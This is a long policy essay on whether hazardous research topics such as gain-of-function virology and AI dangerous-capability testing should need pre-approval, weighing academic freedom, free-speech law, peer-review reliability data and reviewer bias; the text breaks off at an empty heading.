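# Pre-approval of hazardous research topics and the limits of academic freedom

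## What academic freedom covers and what pre-approval restricts

Topic pre-approval is a requirement that someone other than the researcher accept the subject of a study before work begins. Most research does not need it, and a historian or chemist with funding can pick a question and start. But governments, universities and companies have asked for advance approval, or considered asking for it, when they feared the subject itself. Examples include work that makes a virus more dangerous and tests of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could help someone build a weapon.

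The usual objection to requiring pre-approval is that it conflicts with academic freedom, the freedom of scholars to choose topics and methods, reach their own conclusions, publish and teach without outside interference. Critics add that reviewers cannot tell in advance how valuable a topic will prove, and that the power to refuse topics will end up with gatekeepers who use it against ideas they dislike. A gatekeeper is any person or body whose refusal stops a study from starting, getting money or being published. These objections are clearly strong when research merely offends people. It is harder to say whether they also hold for research that could help someone kill a great many people, and the answer depends largely on which freedom a rule restricts and which harm it targets.

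### The freedom to research

American usage goes back to 1915, when the University of Pennsylvania dismissed Scott Nearing, an economist who had campaigned against child labour. According to Callender's *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?*, the university's trustees represented firms that relied on such labour directly or indirectly. The newly founded American Association of University Professors (AAUP) investigated the case, found a violation, and published a general statement of principles the same year.

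That statement, the AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*, divided academic freedom into freedom of inquiry and research, freedom of teaching, and freedom of "extramural utterance and action", meaning what professors say and do outside the university. It then set research aside, because the committee that drafted it thought research was safe almost everywhere, and focused on interference by trustees. It argued that a professor answers to the public and to the judgment of his own profession, and that a lay board was not competent to judge his conclusions and no one could be sure of its motives. The Declaration accepted some restraint on scholars but held that their profession should impose it. It calls "complete and unlimited freedom to pursue inquiry" part of the first condition of progress, yet its case against interference is mostly a case against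 interference by laymen. If a panel of virologists refused to approve a colleague's topic, the refusal would conflict with that phrase but not clearly with the Declaration's reasons for opposing interference.

Later writers have divided the freedom to research into parts. Callender lists the freedom to choose a topic, choose a method, reach one's own conclusions, and decide whether to publish. These freedoms overlap. *Who Decides a Scientist's Research Agenda?*, a 2025 article on German professors, points out that shaping a topic already involves choosing theories and methods, so a rule that bans a method can also rule out part of the topic.

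Callender also borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between freedom of ends and freedom of means (*Scientific freedom*, 2010). Freedom of ends is the choice of research topic, and freedom of means is access to the resources the research needs, such as money, equipment and staff. Other writers use "means" to refer to methods, as a 2025 text from Freie Universität Berlin does when it reports a consensus that morality may limit the means of inquiry. In Wilholt's sense, a body that denies someone resources leaves their choice of topic formally intact. Academic freedom is normally a freedom from interference, and it does not entitle anyone to a grant. Callender adds that most research in a modern university depends heavily on outside money, so researchers who lose the means often cannot pursue the topic.

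How much is lost by restricting a topic depends partly on why a society should grant these freedoms at all. Wilholt (2012) rejects the simplest justification, that seeking knowledge is part of personal autonomy. That might protect a person who investigates at his own expense, but it does not explain why publicly funded science should be free, any more than the usefulness of public roads gives anyone a freedom to build them. He finds an epistemic and a political argument more convincing. The epistemic argument is that nobody knows beforehand which approaches will succeed, so a community does well to let researchers try many. Wilholt thinks this supports free choice of method more strongly than free choice of question, since industrial laboratories and targeted programmes have produced plenty of innovation with moderately restricted topics. The political argument is that citizens need knowledge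 the government has not steered if they are to form their own views of the government, which supports keeping public authorities out of decisions about what gets studied.

If Wilholt is right, the epistemic argument is weaker for the freedom to choose research topics, which pre-approval restricts, and the political argument counts most against pre-approval when the state or a comparably powerful body grants it. He considers neither argument absolute.

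### Five places to stop a study

In a hypothetical study, a university virologist wants to know which changes would let a bird flu virus spread between people, and whether poultry workers already carry antibodies that would protect them. Half the work involves altered virus in a secure laboratory, and the other half needs blood samples from a few hundred workers. The laboratory half is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Policy on such research, including the US government's 2026 policy, focuses on work that makes pathogens more dangerous.

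Topic approval comes earliest, so if a panel refuses the subject, the virologist has no method to choose and nothing to publish. The panel can err by refusing a study that would have done more good than harm (a false rejection) or by allowing one that does more harm than good (a false approval).

If the panel agrees, the blood-sample part of the project goes to an ethics committee, which reviews studies before they start, mainly to protect the people studied. In the United States this is called an institutional review board, or IRB. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* require the board to make several findings, including that the study minimises risks to its subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge, that the selection of subjects is equitable, and that the researchers will seek informed consent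 and protect privacy. These requirements restrict method. For example, the board might make the virologist rewrite a consent form or store names apart from test results. Under the regulation, boards must also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge. So officially the board cannot consider whether someone might later misuse the virus findings, and it has no say over the laboratory part unless that involves data about living people. In practice, Callender notes, these reviews can also restrict topic, conclusions and publication, and there is some evidence that committees have refused studies on political grounds.

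A funder that refuses a grant takes away means in Wilholt's sense. The virologist may look for another sponsor, though few will pay for a high-security laboratory. The situation is different when a sponsor is willing and the university refuses the money. Opponents of such bans argue that the university has no business blocking support they have found, without claiming that anyone owes them support. Callender recounts that in 2007 a faculty council of the University of California rejected a proposed ban on tobacco-industry money by 43 votes to 4, citing academic freedom.

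After the work is finished, a funder, an employer or a government agency may insist on reading the manuscript and may cut passages or forbid publication. This publication review does not restrict the choice of topic or method, but it happens when the knowledge already exists in the team's notebooks and heads. Withholding the work also removes it from the scrutiny that makes it science. According to Callender, universities that refuse classified research most often do so because colleagues cannot check it and students cannot learn from it.

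Under liability after the fact, the virologist can choose the topic, do the work and publish without being stopped, but faces damages, fines or prison if harm follows. Of the five controls, this one leaves researchers the most freedom, and it relies entirely on the threat of punishment to make them careful. Relying on that threat is reasonable for libel but not for an epidemic, because no defendant could pay for the harm.

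### Prior restraint and the content of research

Prior restraint is the legal term for an authority stopping expression before it happens rather than penalising it afterwards. Topic approval and publication review look like prior restraint, and liability is the alternative. English-speaking lawyers have distrusted prior restraint for centuries, because until 1695 England licensed its printers and nobody could publish without the approval of state or church. *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a page of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, traces how American courts responded to that history. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court voided, by five votes to four, a law that let judges ban future issues of a "scandalous" newspaper, and held that punishment after the fact was the proper remedy for abuses. The Court now applies a heavy presumption against any system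 of prior restraint.

The presumption has limits that are relevant to hazardous research. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing classified documents on the Vietnam War. It lost, but at least five of the nine Justices accepted that some prior restraints could be constitutional. Justice Stewart would have allowed one where disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. In 1979 a federal court barred a magazine from publishing an article that the government said would reveal information about nuclear weapons. No higher court reviewed the order, which lapsed only when the same information appeared elsewhere.

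A second legal distinction is between content-based and content-neutral restrictions. A ban on studying how bird flu becomes transmissible is content-based because it depends on the subject of the research, while a rule requiring laboratories to lock their freezers is content-neutral because it applies whatever the scientists are studying. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech*, an overview for members of the US Congress, counts subject matter, topic and viewpoint as content. Courts typically apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test, and courts apply a less demanding one to content-neutral rules.

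The Congressional Research Service's *Refining Reed* explains that until 2015, a law that singled out one subject could sometimes get the milder test if its purpose had nothing to do with the message. The Court applied that test to zoning limits on adult cinemas because the city's concern was the surrounding streets, not the films. *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) put more weight on the wording of the law. A rule on dangerous viruses may be meant only to prevent laboratory escapes and still name a subject in its text, so it is hard to predict how a court would classify it.

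That assumes that an experiment counts as expression. The Supreme Court has said that the First Amendment protects academic freedom but has not defined the term. Chen (2015) argues in *Constitutional Analysis of Research Ethics Review Laws* that the protection should cover planning and carrying out research as well as publishing it, because a right to publish is worth little if the state may block every step that leads to a result. The Court reasoned similarly that journalists need some protection when they gather news.

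On that view, ethics review becomes a constitutional problem as soon as the law compels it. Denmark punishes researchers who skip the required review with a fine or up to four months in prison, and Norway with up to a year, or three in particularly aggravated cases. The main American rule, the Common Rule, is milder for private institutions. It makes review a condition of federal research money, which an institution risks losing if it breaks the rule. The law professor Philip Hamburger has nonetheless called the requirement a licensing of speech. James Weinstein, another law professor, has defended it, arguing that it does not target what researchers communicate and that, for private researchers, it is only a funding condition.

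Chen takes a position between them, comparing ethics review to parade permits. The Supreme Court upheld a New Hampshire permit system in 1941 because officials could consider only the time, place and manner of a march. In 1965 it struck down a Louisiana law that left officials free to decide which views people could express in the streets. By this reasoning, an ethics law is acceptable if it confines the committee to protecting participants' health, liberty, privacy and similar interests. The Common Rule fails because its criteria are abstract and it doesn't limit boards to them, so a board can refuse a study whose viewpoint it dislikes without breaking any rule. Chen would narrow the boards' power but keep the boards, since researchers with a study to finish are poor judges of their subjects' interests. The instruction to ignore long-range effects slightly weakens Chen's criticism of the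 Common Rule, but a board that must weigh "the importance of the knowledge" still has reason to judge the topic.

The same objection applies more strongly to topic pre-approval than to ethics review. Chen's remedy is to remove the committee's authority over content, but a topic panel without that authority would have nothing to do. Defenders of pre-approval need another argument, perhaps that making a virus is conduct rather than speech, or that the danger is of the exceptional kind Justice Stewart described.

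### Four sources of harm

The poultry study could do harm in four ways. The first is injury to the people studied. A worker could faint or pick up an infection when giving blood, or suffer if a list of names leaked. The second is an accident, in which altered virus escapes from the laboratory and could injure people who had never heard of the research. The third is misuse of results, in which someone uses the published results to make a dangerous virus on purpose. The fourth is a social effect of the conclusion. If the study found that poultry workers often carry the virus without symptoms, landlords and employers who believed it might begin to shun them, even if the research involved no laboratory work and nobody meant harm.

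Injuries to subjects and laboratory accidents come from doing the work, so rules about consent, containment and training can reduce them whatever the study is trying to find out. Those rules do not prevent misuse or social effects that result from people knowing the answer. To prevent these, a gatekeeper has to stop the question from being studied or keep the answer from spreading, and the law of free expression treats such restrictions with the most suspicion. The distinction is less clear in pathogen research, because the topic can itself determine how bad an accident would be. A panel might refuse to allow the bird flu work purely for fear of a leak, with no view on whether anyone should know the result.

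Discussions of forbidden research often mix together the harm of people using a method and the harm of people believing a finding. Callender's examples of research whose content might be harmful enough to raise the question of a ban include chemical and biological warfare, gain-of-function virology and racial differences in IQ. Weapons research is worrying because someone might use the method, while the worry about IQ research is mainly what people will come to believe about others or feel justified in doing to them, so an argument against vetting one may not apply to the other.

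### Dual-use research, information hazards and AI testing

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. The virologist's list of worrying changes would qualify, because health agencies could use it to decide which infected flocks to cull first, and a person with a laboratory and bad intentions could use it as a guide. An information hazard is any risk that arises from the spread of true information, whether or not it came from research. For example, the guards' timetable at a bank vault is an information hazard even though it isn't research.

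AI developers run tests that raise the same difficulty. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. Testers might ask a chatbot the questions that an untrained person would need answered to make a poison, and have chemists grade the replies. Red-teaming means authorised attempts to make a system fail or behave harmfully, to find its weaknesses. A company might pay people to spend a week trying to persuade its chatbot to give advice that its developers trained it to refuse. A single project may include both kinds of test.

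Either can leave behind a hazardous record, such as a correct answer about the poison or a phrase that reliably defeats the safeguards. The subject under test is usually software, so an American ethics committee would often have no jurisdiction over the work. Even where it did, under the rule on long-range effects it should disregard what a reader might later do with the results.

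## Can reviewers judge the future value of a research topic?

A topic panel has to estimate what people will do with knowledge that does not exist yet. Critics of topic pre-approval think nobody can do this well enough to justify a veto. Their argument has four steps:

1. Much of the value of research comes from uses that nobody foresaw when the work began.
2. Reviewers cannot forecast those uses.
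3. A panel that weighs a topic's likely benefits against its risks will therefore undervalue some studies and make false rejections.
4. Nobody sees what the refusals cost, since a study that never started leaves no results to miss, so the panel never finds out that it is too strict.

If all this is right, topic review has greater downsides than its supporters can see. Whether they outweigh its benefits also depends on how much harm the panel prevents, which the four steps don't address.

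### Uses that nobody foresaw

In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, the American education reformer Flexner (1939) recalls that George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, called Marconi the most useful scientist in the world. Flexner replied that Marconi had been inevitable. Maxwell had worked out the mathematics of electromagnetism in 1865 and Hertz had detected the waves in 1887 and 1888, neither with a use in mind, and in Flexner's view only a technical detail remained for Marconi. Among Flexner's many other examples is Paul Ehrlich, who as a medical student in Strasbourg neglected his dissections to play with coloured dyes. Hospitals later used his stains every day to examine blood. Mathematicians developed probability theory to understand gambling, and it became the basis of insurance. Flexner advised leaving such people alone, and accepted that this would free some harmless cranks and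 waste some money.

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) argues that a central authority would choose research problems less well than the scientists it supervises: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, compares research to a group assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They work fastest if everyone can see the whole puzzle, because each piece one helper fits creates an opening that another is best placed to notice. If a director decides every move, the group can do no more than one person could. Scientists likewise choose their next problem in the light of what others have just published. Each step depends on results that did not exist a step earlier, so nobody can plan the sequence, and the practical benefits are even harder to predict.

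Polanyi's main example comes from a BBC programme in January 1945, when someone asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and within months the first atomic bomb exploded. The example is weaker than it looks, because the Manhattan Project had been working on the bomb in secret since 1942 and plenty of physicists could have answered the question. Polanyi partly concedes this, but argues that Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb at the turn of the century, when a dozen or more major discoveries still lay between it and relativity. Although people close to an application can often foresee it, Polanyi's argument does support the narrower claim that reviewers cannot forecast uses that are many discoveries away.

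Flexner's cases are all successes, so they cannot show how often idle curiosity leads to something useful. A panel looking for danger also would not have stopped Maxwell or Ehrlich. The argument is strongest for work like the virologist's bird flu study, where a panel can easily picture the epidemic but may have no idea what else the work could lead to. In the 1960s few people expected that research on the enzymes bacteria use to cut DNA would give biologists their basic tools for splicing genes. Research that looks too risky may even produce a vaccine or diagnostic test for the danger that worried the panel.

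### Bans written into law

Most of the other objections to banning research by statute would hold even if reviewers had perfect foresight. One is that legislators describe science badly. After the cloning of Dolly the sheep, legislators in at least 26 American states introduced bills against human cloning, with at least 14 different definitions of it. Some of the wording would have criminalized almost everyone working in biotechnology, or the parents of identical twins. In 2004 voters in Mendocino County, California, banned growing certain genetically modified organisms through a measure that wrongly defined DNA as "a complex protein".

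Statutes also outlast the science behind them. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, at a time when people thought carcinogens were rare. Researchers soon found evidence that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Courts still refused to let regulators exempt additives that posed trivial risks, and Congress did not change the law until 1996.

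A national ban applies only within one country, and some prominent embryonic stem cell scientists moved to countries that welcomed the research. An international ban would prevent this, but governments find it hard to agree on one. At the United Nations, every country on record opposed cloning to produce a child, but a proposed ban still failed because they could not agree whether to ban cloning for medical treatment as well. Legislators also respond to headlines and lobbies, and few voters will campaign for research whose benefits are distant and uncertain.

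These are good reasons to limit statutes to the most severe risks, draft them narrowly, and rely on codes of conduct, voluntary standards or limits on publication for the rest. They are weaker reasons to oppose a panel that decides case by case, because a panel can read the actual proposal instead of applying a definition written years earlier, and it can change its policy quickly. But this flexibility requires discretion, which Chen objected to in ethics boards. The more discretion a panel has, the more it matters whether its members can judge what a topic is worth.

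### What peer review can predict

A direct test of whether reviewers can forecast a topic's value would need topics that a panel had refused and that someone then studied anyway. The nearest substitute is peer review, in which experts score grant applications or papers and others can later compare the scores with what happened. But a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, found "little empirical evidence on the effects of grant-giving peer review", as *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports.

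The result most favourable to reviewers comes from a study of more than 130,000 project grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. Review panels had given each application a percentile score. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that grants with a score one standard deviation worse tended to earn 15% fewer citations. They also tended to produce 19% fewer papers with a high impact, and 14% fewer patents followed from them. The economists who did the study compared grants that the same panel scored in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. So the reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV, and the claim that experts cannot forecast at all is too strong.

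In 2016 Fang, Bowen and Casadevall re-analysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. They also split the grants at the median number of citations and measured how well the scores separated the two halves. The "area under the curve" was 0.54, which means that if one grant is drawn at random from each half, the more cited grant has the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 334 produced no citations at all. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could just identify the top fifth of applications and let NIH choose among them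 by lottery.

The two findings are compatible. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels may be able to recognise the top 2% and the weak applications but be close to guessing in between, where funders draw the line. The findings also differ partly because removing the worse-scoring grants leaves less variation in quality for any score to detect. It matters more for topic approval that both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded. They can't show what rejected applicants would have discovered, so the loss from false rejections remains invisible, as the critics say.

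Reviewers also often disagree with one another. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and that each rejected about half of what the other accepted. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found disagreement on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The committees agreed even less on which papers should get the conference's more prestigious slots. One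 chose 29 papers and the other 25, and only three were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence also followed up on the 2014 papers. After they corrected for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the remaining variation in scores reflected individual reviewers' own opinions. Scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later among 414 accepted papers, though higher scores did go with more citations among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

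Grant reviewers may have the same strength. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Some of that gap comes from the position of the funding cut-off. The poorer applications covered a wider range of scores, so two reviewers could give very different scores that both fell below the cut-off.

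The newest large study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), from Norway, analysed 134,991 reviews from four funders and found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65. A value of 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from the applications, and researchers commonly call 0.75 good. Only about 3% of the disagreement came from reviewers who consistently stood out, so replacing them would achieve little. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did. Adding reviewers would help, but at the agreement levels that earlier studies found for single reviewers, a funder would need 6 to 15 per application to reach 0.75. Even then, the panel could be consistently wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if they both accepted papers by counting the references.

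Researchers are not obviously better than reviewers at judging the value of their own proposed work. In 2021 the typical NeurIPS author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, but about 26% of papers were accepted. Co-authors disagreed over which of their joint papers was better roughly a third of the time. Predicting a committee's decision is different from predicting the value of the work, but these results cast some doubt on Polanyi's assumption that the scientist nearest the problem knows best.

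### From proposals to topics

These studies are about quality, meaning roughly whether a piece of work is sound, original and likely to attract citations compared with others in its field. A topic panel has the harder job of weighing possible benefits against possible harms over decades, before there are any results to read. If experts can barely rank good proposals in their own specialty by future citations, they probably cannot estimate what a whole topic will be worth in thirty years, and to that extent the evidence supports the critics.

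One episode in Polanyi's essay is more relevant to judging topics. In 1945 the committee that distributed British university grants asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list subjects that deserved more support. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. Sir Charles Darwin, the physicist who had signed the request, called the committees' reports "rather disappointing", and the exercise ended after a year with little effect on the universities. Polanyi took this as proof that no central body could improve on scientists' own choices. This is one anecdote from a man who opposed the project from the start, and he did not check the list against the subjects that later proved important. Still, the Royal Society was about as qualified to judge topics as any panel could have been.

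None of this shows that reviewers cannot recognise danger, since nobody asked them to look for it. The closest evidence comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Beygelzimer and colleagues compared the flags on the duplicated papers. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the flags were not purely random, but each set of committees missed most of the papers the other had flagged. The reviewers were volunteers who were unsure what to flag, and the form covered privacy and discrimination as well as harmful applications. Specialists with a clear definition of a hazard ought to do better, though the experiment can't show by how much.

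A topic panel could test itself the same way, by sending a sample of proposals to a second panel and comparing the decisions. This would show how arbitrary the decisions are without anyone having to carry out the research.

### When review is worth its cost

Whether these errors make topic review a bad idea depends on the size of the harms and benefits at stake. Suppose that, without review, every proposed project would go ahead. A share q of the projects are harmful and cause a loss of H each, while the others bring an average benefit of B. Reviewers catch a share s of the harmful projects and wrongly reject a share f of the good ones. Review costs c per project.

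For each project proposed, review then prevents harm worth qsH on average. It also destroys benefits worth (1 − q)fB and uses up c. So review pays if

qsH > (1 − q)fB + c.

If 1% of 1,000 projects are harmful, and reviewers catch 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly reject 20% of the good ones, they stop 7 harmful projects and 198 good ones. Even if review costs nothing, it is worthwhile only if each harmful project does more than 198/7, or about 28, times as much harm as a good one does good. If each review costs 1% of the benefit of a good project, the figure rises to about 30.

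When c is zero, the threshold is (1 − q)/q multiplied by f/s. The first ratio depends on how rare harmful projects are, and the second on how well reviewers distinguish them from good ones. The table shows how much the threshold changes as these ratios vary.

| Harmful share (q) | Harmful projects caught (s) | Good projects rejected (f) | H must exceed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 20% | 28B |
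| 1% | 70% | 5% | 7B |
| 1% | 24% | 20% | 82B |
| 1% | 20% | 20% | 99B |
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.6B |
| 0.1% | 70% | 20% | 285B |

In the fourth row, the reviewers reject good and harmful projects at the same rate, so their choices are no better than chance. Review is then worthwhile only where cancelling every project would also be worthwhile.

The third row assumes that a panel separates harmful from harmless projects no better than NIH scores separated the more cited grants from the less cited. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, a panel that rejected 20% of good projects would catch only about 24% of harmful ones. Catching 70% while still rejecting only 20% of good projects would require an area under the curve of about 0.83, but Fang and colleagues found 0.54. The figure of 28 is therefore too favourable to reviewers, unless harm is much easier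 to recognise than scientific promise.

Review may still be worthwhile if it catches few harmful projects, because a lenient panel also rejects few good ones. The NeurIPS committees each flagged under 3% of the duplicated papers. The overlap in their flags roughly suggests that each caught about 13% of the real problems. If so, and if a conference refused every paper they flagged, the threshold at q = 1% would be about 20B, which is lower than 28B. But such a panel would let nearly nine in ten harmful projects through.

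For most topics, H is far less than 28 times B. A bad study usually wastes money or misleads a field until someone corrects it, and compulsory review of every such topic would do more damage than it prevented. But H could easily exceed 28 times B for a study that might start an epidemic, so the inequality is not an argument against all topic review.

B is also an average raised by a few enormous successes, which restates Flexner's point. If panels refuse original work more often than routine work, the loss from each false rejection is greater than B. Polanyi admits that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses unorthodox work of great merit. The NIH data give some reason to doubt that panels do this systematically, since projects with better scores produced more high-impact publications, though only among funded projects.

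### Unforeseen harm, delay and the choices funders make

Defenders of topic review can answer that harm is as hard to foresee as benefit, so unpredictability gives no reason to favour freedom. Innocent curiosity may lead to a weapon as often as to a discovery like Ehrlich's. Polanyi's own example of an unforeseen use is a bomb. Flexner notes that the study of carbon compounds led to nitroglycerine as well as dyes, and that soldiers used the aeroplane for destruction "of which no one had ever dreamed".

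This is a fair criticism of anyone who counts only the happy surprises, but it doesn't help the case for a panel. Reviewers cannot catch a harm that nobody can foresee, so s falls towards f and the threshold rises towards the 99B in the table. A defender of the panel has to show that harms are easier to foresee than benefits. Some plausibly are, because they follow directly from the work. The hazard is clear from the title of a proposal to make a virus spread more easily, while any treatment that comes of it may depend on discoveries by other people. How far this asymmetry extends depends on the field, and peer review of ordinary proposals cannot settle it.

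A second reply is that refusing a study rarely destroys the knowledge. Another laboratory may find it a few years later, or the same scientist may take the project abroad. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues, so a false rejection often delays B rather than eliminating it. But harmful projects can move too. If half of all refused projects go ahead elsewhere with the same effects, both sides of the inequality fall by half, and the threshold stays at 28B if review is free. Review then achieves less, so any cost is harder to justify.

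The threshold does change if harmful and beneficial projects respond differently to refusal. Suppose half of the wrongly refused projects eventually go ahead elsewhere with their benefits intact, while the harmful ones stay stopped. H then needs to be only about 14 times B. If instead half of the harmful projects move abroad and the beneficial ones are abandoned, H needs to be about 57 times B. A panel is in this worse position if only conscientious researchers obey its refusals.

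Finally, funders already choose among topics, and hardly anyone calls that an attack on science. Polanyi himself wanted scientific opinion to direct grants towards the most promising subjects, and said of the resulting mistakes that "these risks have to be taken". If experts may judge a topic's promise when they award grants, it seems odd to call them incompetent to judge whether it is safe to study.

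Funders, however, have to choose, because they cannot pay for everything. When a funder wrongly rejects a proposal, the money goes to another proposal, and society loses only the difference in value between the two. A topic panel has no fixed budget to divide among proposals and could approve everything. Its mistakes may still do less harm than they seem to, because a virologist who cannot study transmission will probably study something else. The loss is then the difference in value between the first choice and the second, which may be small for a scientist with several good ideas. But a scientist turned down by one funder can apply to another, and reviewers disagree enough to make a second opinion worth having. A panel with legal authority over a topic removes that chance throughout its jurisdiction.

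## Biased reviewers and how institutions can limit them

The NIH and NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about much of what they read, even though, as far as anyone knows, they were trying to judge fairly. Critics of topic pre-approval expect a panel to do worse. They argue that no list of rules can settle in advance which topics are too dangerous, so panel members have to use judgment, and their politics, careers and employers will influence it. Unlike random errors, which affect all kinds of research, a bias repeatedly affects the same kind.

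"Bias" covers several problems. A reviewer may refuse work because she dislikes what it might find or fears the blame if it goes wrong. She may approve work because her employer pays for it. A government may also make the decision for her. Some of these biases lead to too many refusals and others to too many approvals, so a safeguard against one can make another worse.

### Political disapproval

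*Human Subjects Review, Personal Values, and the Regulation of Social Science Research* (Ceci, Peters and Plotkin, 1985) reports the best-known experiment on political bias. In it, 157 university ethics committees reviewed hypothetical proposals for studies of discrimination in hiring. Some proposals were for politically sensitive studies, such as whether employers discriminated by race. Others were for studies of discrimination against short or overweight applicants. Some versions raised an ethical problem, such as deceiving participants, but the sensitive and non-sensitive proposals treated the people studied in the same way. Committees rejected the sensitive proposals about twice as often, and the main reason they gave was the political impact of the possible findings.

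American ethics committees were already supposed to ignore such long-range effects, so telling reviewers to leave politics out may achieve little.

Honeycutt and Weiss write from the standpoint of FIRE, an American free-speech group that is very critical of ethics committees, but even they call the experiment's evidence tentative in *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*. The proposals were hypothetical, so no applicant could answer questions or negotiate changes, as real applicants do. The design also can't separate partisanship from a dislike of controversy, since a committee with no view on racial discrimination would have rejected the same proposals if it dreaded angry letters.

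Individual cases have the same ambiguity. In the late 1990s the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Melvin Guyer investigated a published case that therapists cited as proof that people can recover buried memories of abuse. Honeycutt and Weiss recount that the chair of the University of Michigan's ethics committee wrote a confidential memo that others used against the pair. Over three years of investigation, Loftus and Guyer faced threats of professional sanctions and the seizure of research materials before both were cleared. The trouble came from people who objected to the research, but it is hard to say how much the committee acted out of ideology and how much to protect the university.

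A panel on dangerous pathogens would meet fewer politically divisive proposals. Whether a virus can spread through the air has no obvious left-wing or right-wing answer. But a panel that may consider any social harm could treat an unwelcome conclusion as a hazard, and its members might sincerely believe they were protecting the public.

### Fear of blame

Even reviewers with no political motives could refuse too many studies. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, draw on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer to explain why. If a regulator allows a study and an epidemic follows, people will blame the regulator. If the study leads to a vaccine fifteen years later, the scientists and the manufacturer will get the credit, and hardly anyone will remember that the regulator allowed it. The regulator therefore has an incentive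 to overestimate harms and underestimate benefits.

Even a moderate bias can change many decisions. Suppose a study has a probability p of causing a loss of H, and otherwise brings a benefit of B. A panel that counted both in full would refuse the study if pH > (1 − p)B. If H is 100 times B, it would refuse any study with more than about a 1% chance of harm. A panel that counted only a tenth of the benefit would refuse any study with more than about a 0.1% chance. It would turn down a study with a 0.5% chance of harm, even though society would gain from it on average.

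The evidence that reviewers behave this way is mostly indirect. Honeycutt and Weiss cite surveys of federally funded investigators and of criminologists, in which many said that ethics committees cared more about protecting themselves or the university from liability than about protecting research subjects. These opinions come from people whom committees had delayed, so they are poor evidence of the committees' motives, though they fit the incentives that Evans and colleagues describe.

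I would expect the incentive to weaken for the very worst harms, though.

An official can lose her job only once, whether a leak kills ten people or ten million, and she may have retired by the time anyone misuses a published result. Fear of blame could therefore make her too strict about small accidents and not strict enough about a pandemic.

A panel's standards may also drift even when nobody is afraid. Honeycutt and Weiss describe an experiment in which the psychologist David Levari and his colleagues asked people to judge the ethics of a long series of research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have approved earlier. The participants were not trained reviewers, and professionals with written criteria might drift less. But a topic panel that succeeded in deterring the most dangerous proposals would face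 the same conditions. It could check for drift by slipping old proposals in among new ones and seeing whether its decisions had changed.

### Reviewers with a stake in approval

In 2014 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee, advised the US government on dual-use biology but had no power to forbid research. NIH coordinated the board and was a main sponsor of the gain-of-function research the board advised on. Evans and colleagues explain that federal law let the overseeing agency choose the members and that the government could dismiss them at will. NIH dismissed the board's remaining original members in July 2014, as worries about laboratory accidents in this research were growing.

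The dismissals show that a funder could remove the people advising on the safety of research it funded, but not that NIH did so to get friendlier advice. Later events count somewhat against that motive. The government paused funding for some gain-of-function studies the same year, and in 2016 the board, with its new members, concluded that some of this research should not be done because the risks outweighed the benefits. Still, an adviser who knows that the funder can dismiss her has a reason to be careful about what she says, even if the funder never uses that power.

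This bias has the opposite effect to fear of blame. A funder gets some of the credit for a discovery, while most of the people who would suffer in an epidemic have no connection with the funder. In the earlier example, a panel that counted the whole benefit but only a tenth of the harm would accept risks of up to about 9%, although the right limit was about 1%. The two biases could cancel out only by luck. AI developers that decide which dangerous tests to run on their own models have a similar conflict of interest.

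### Governments as gatekeepers

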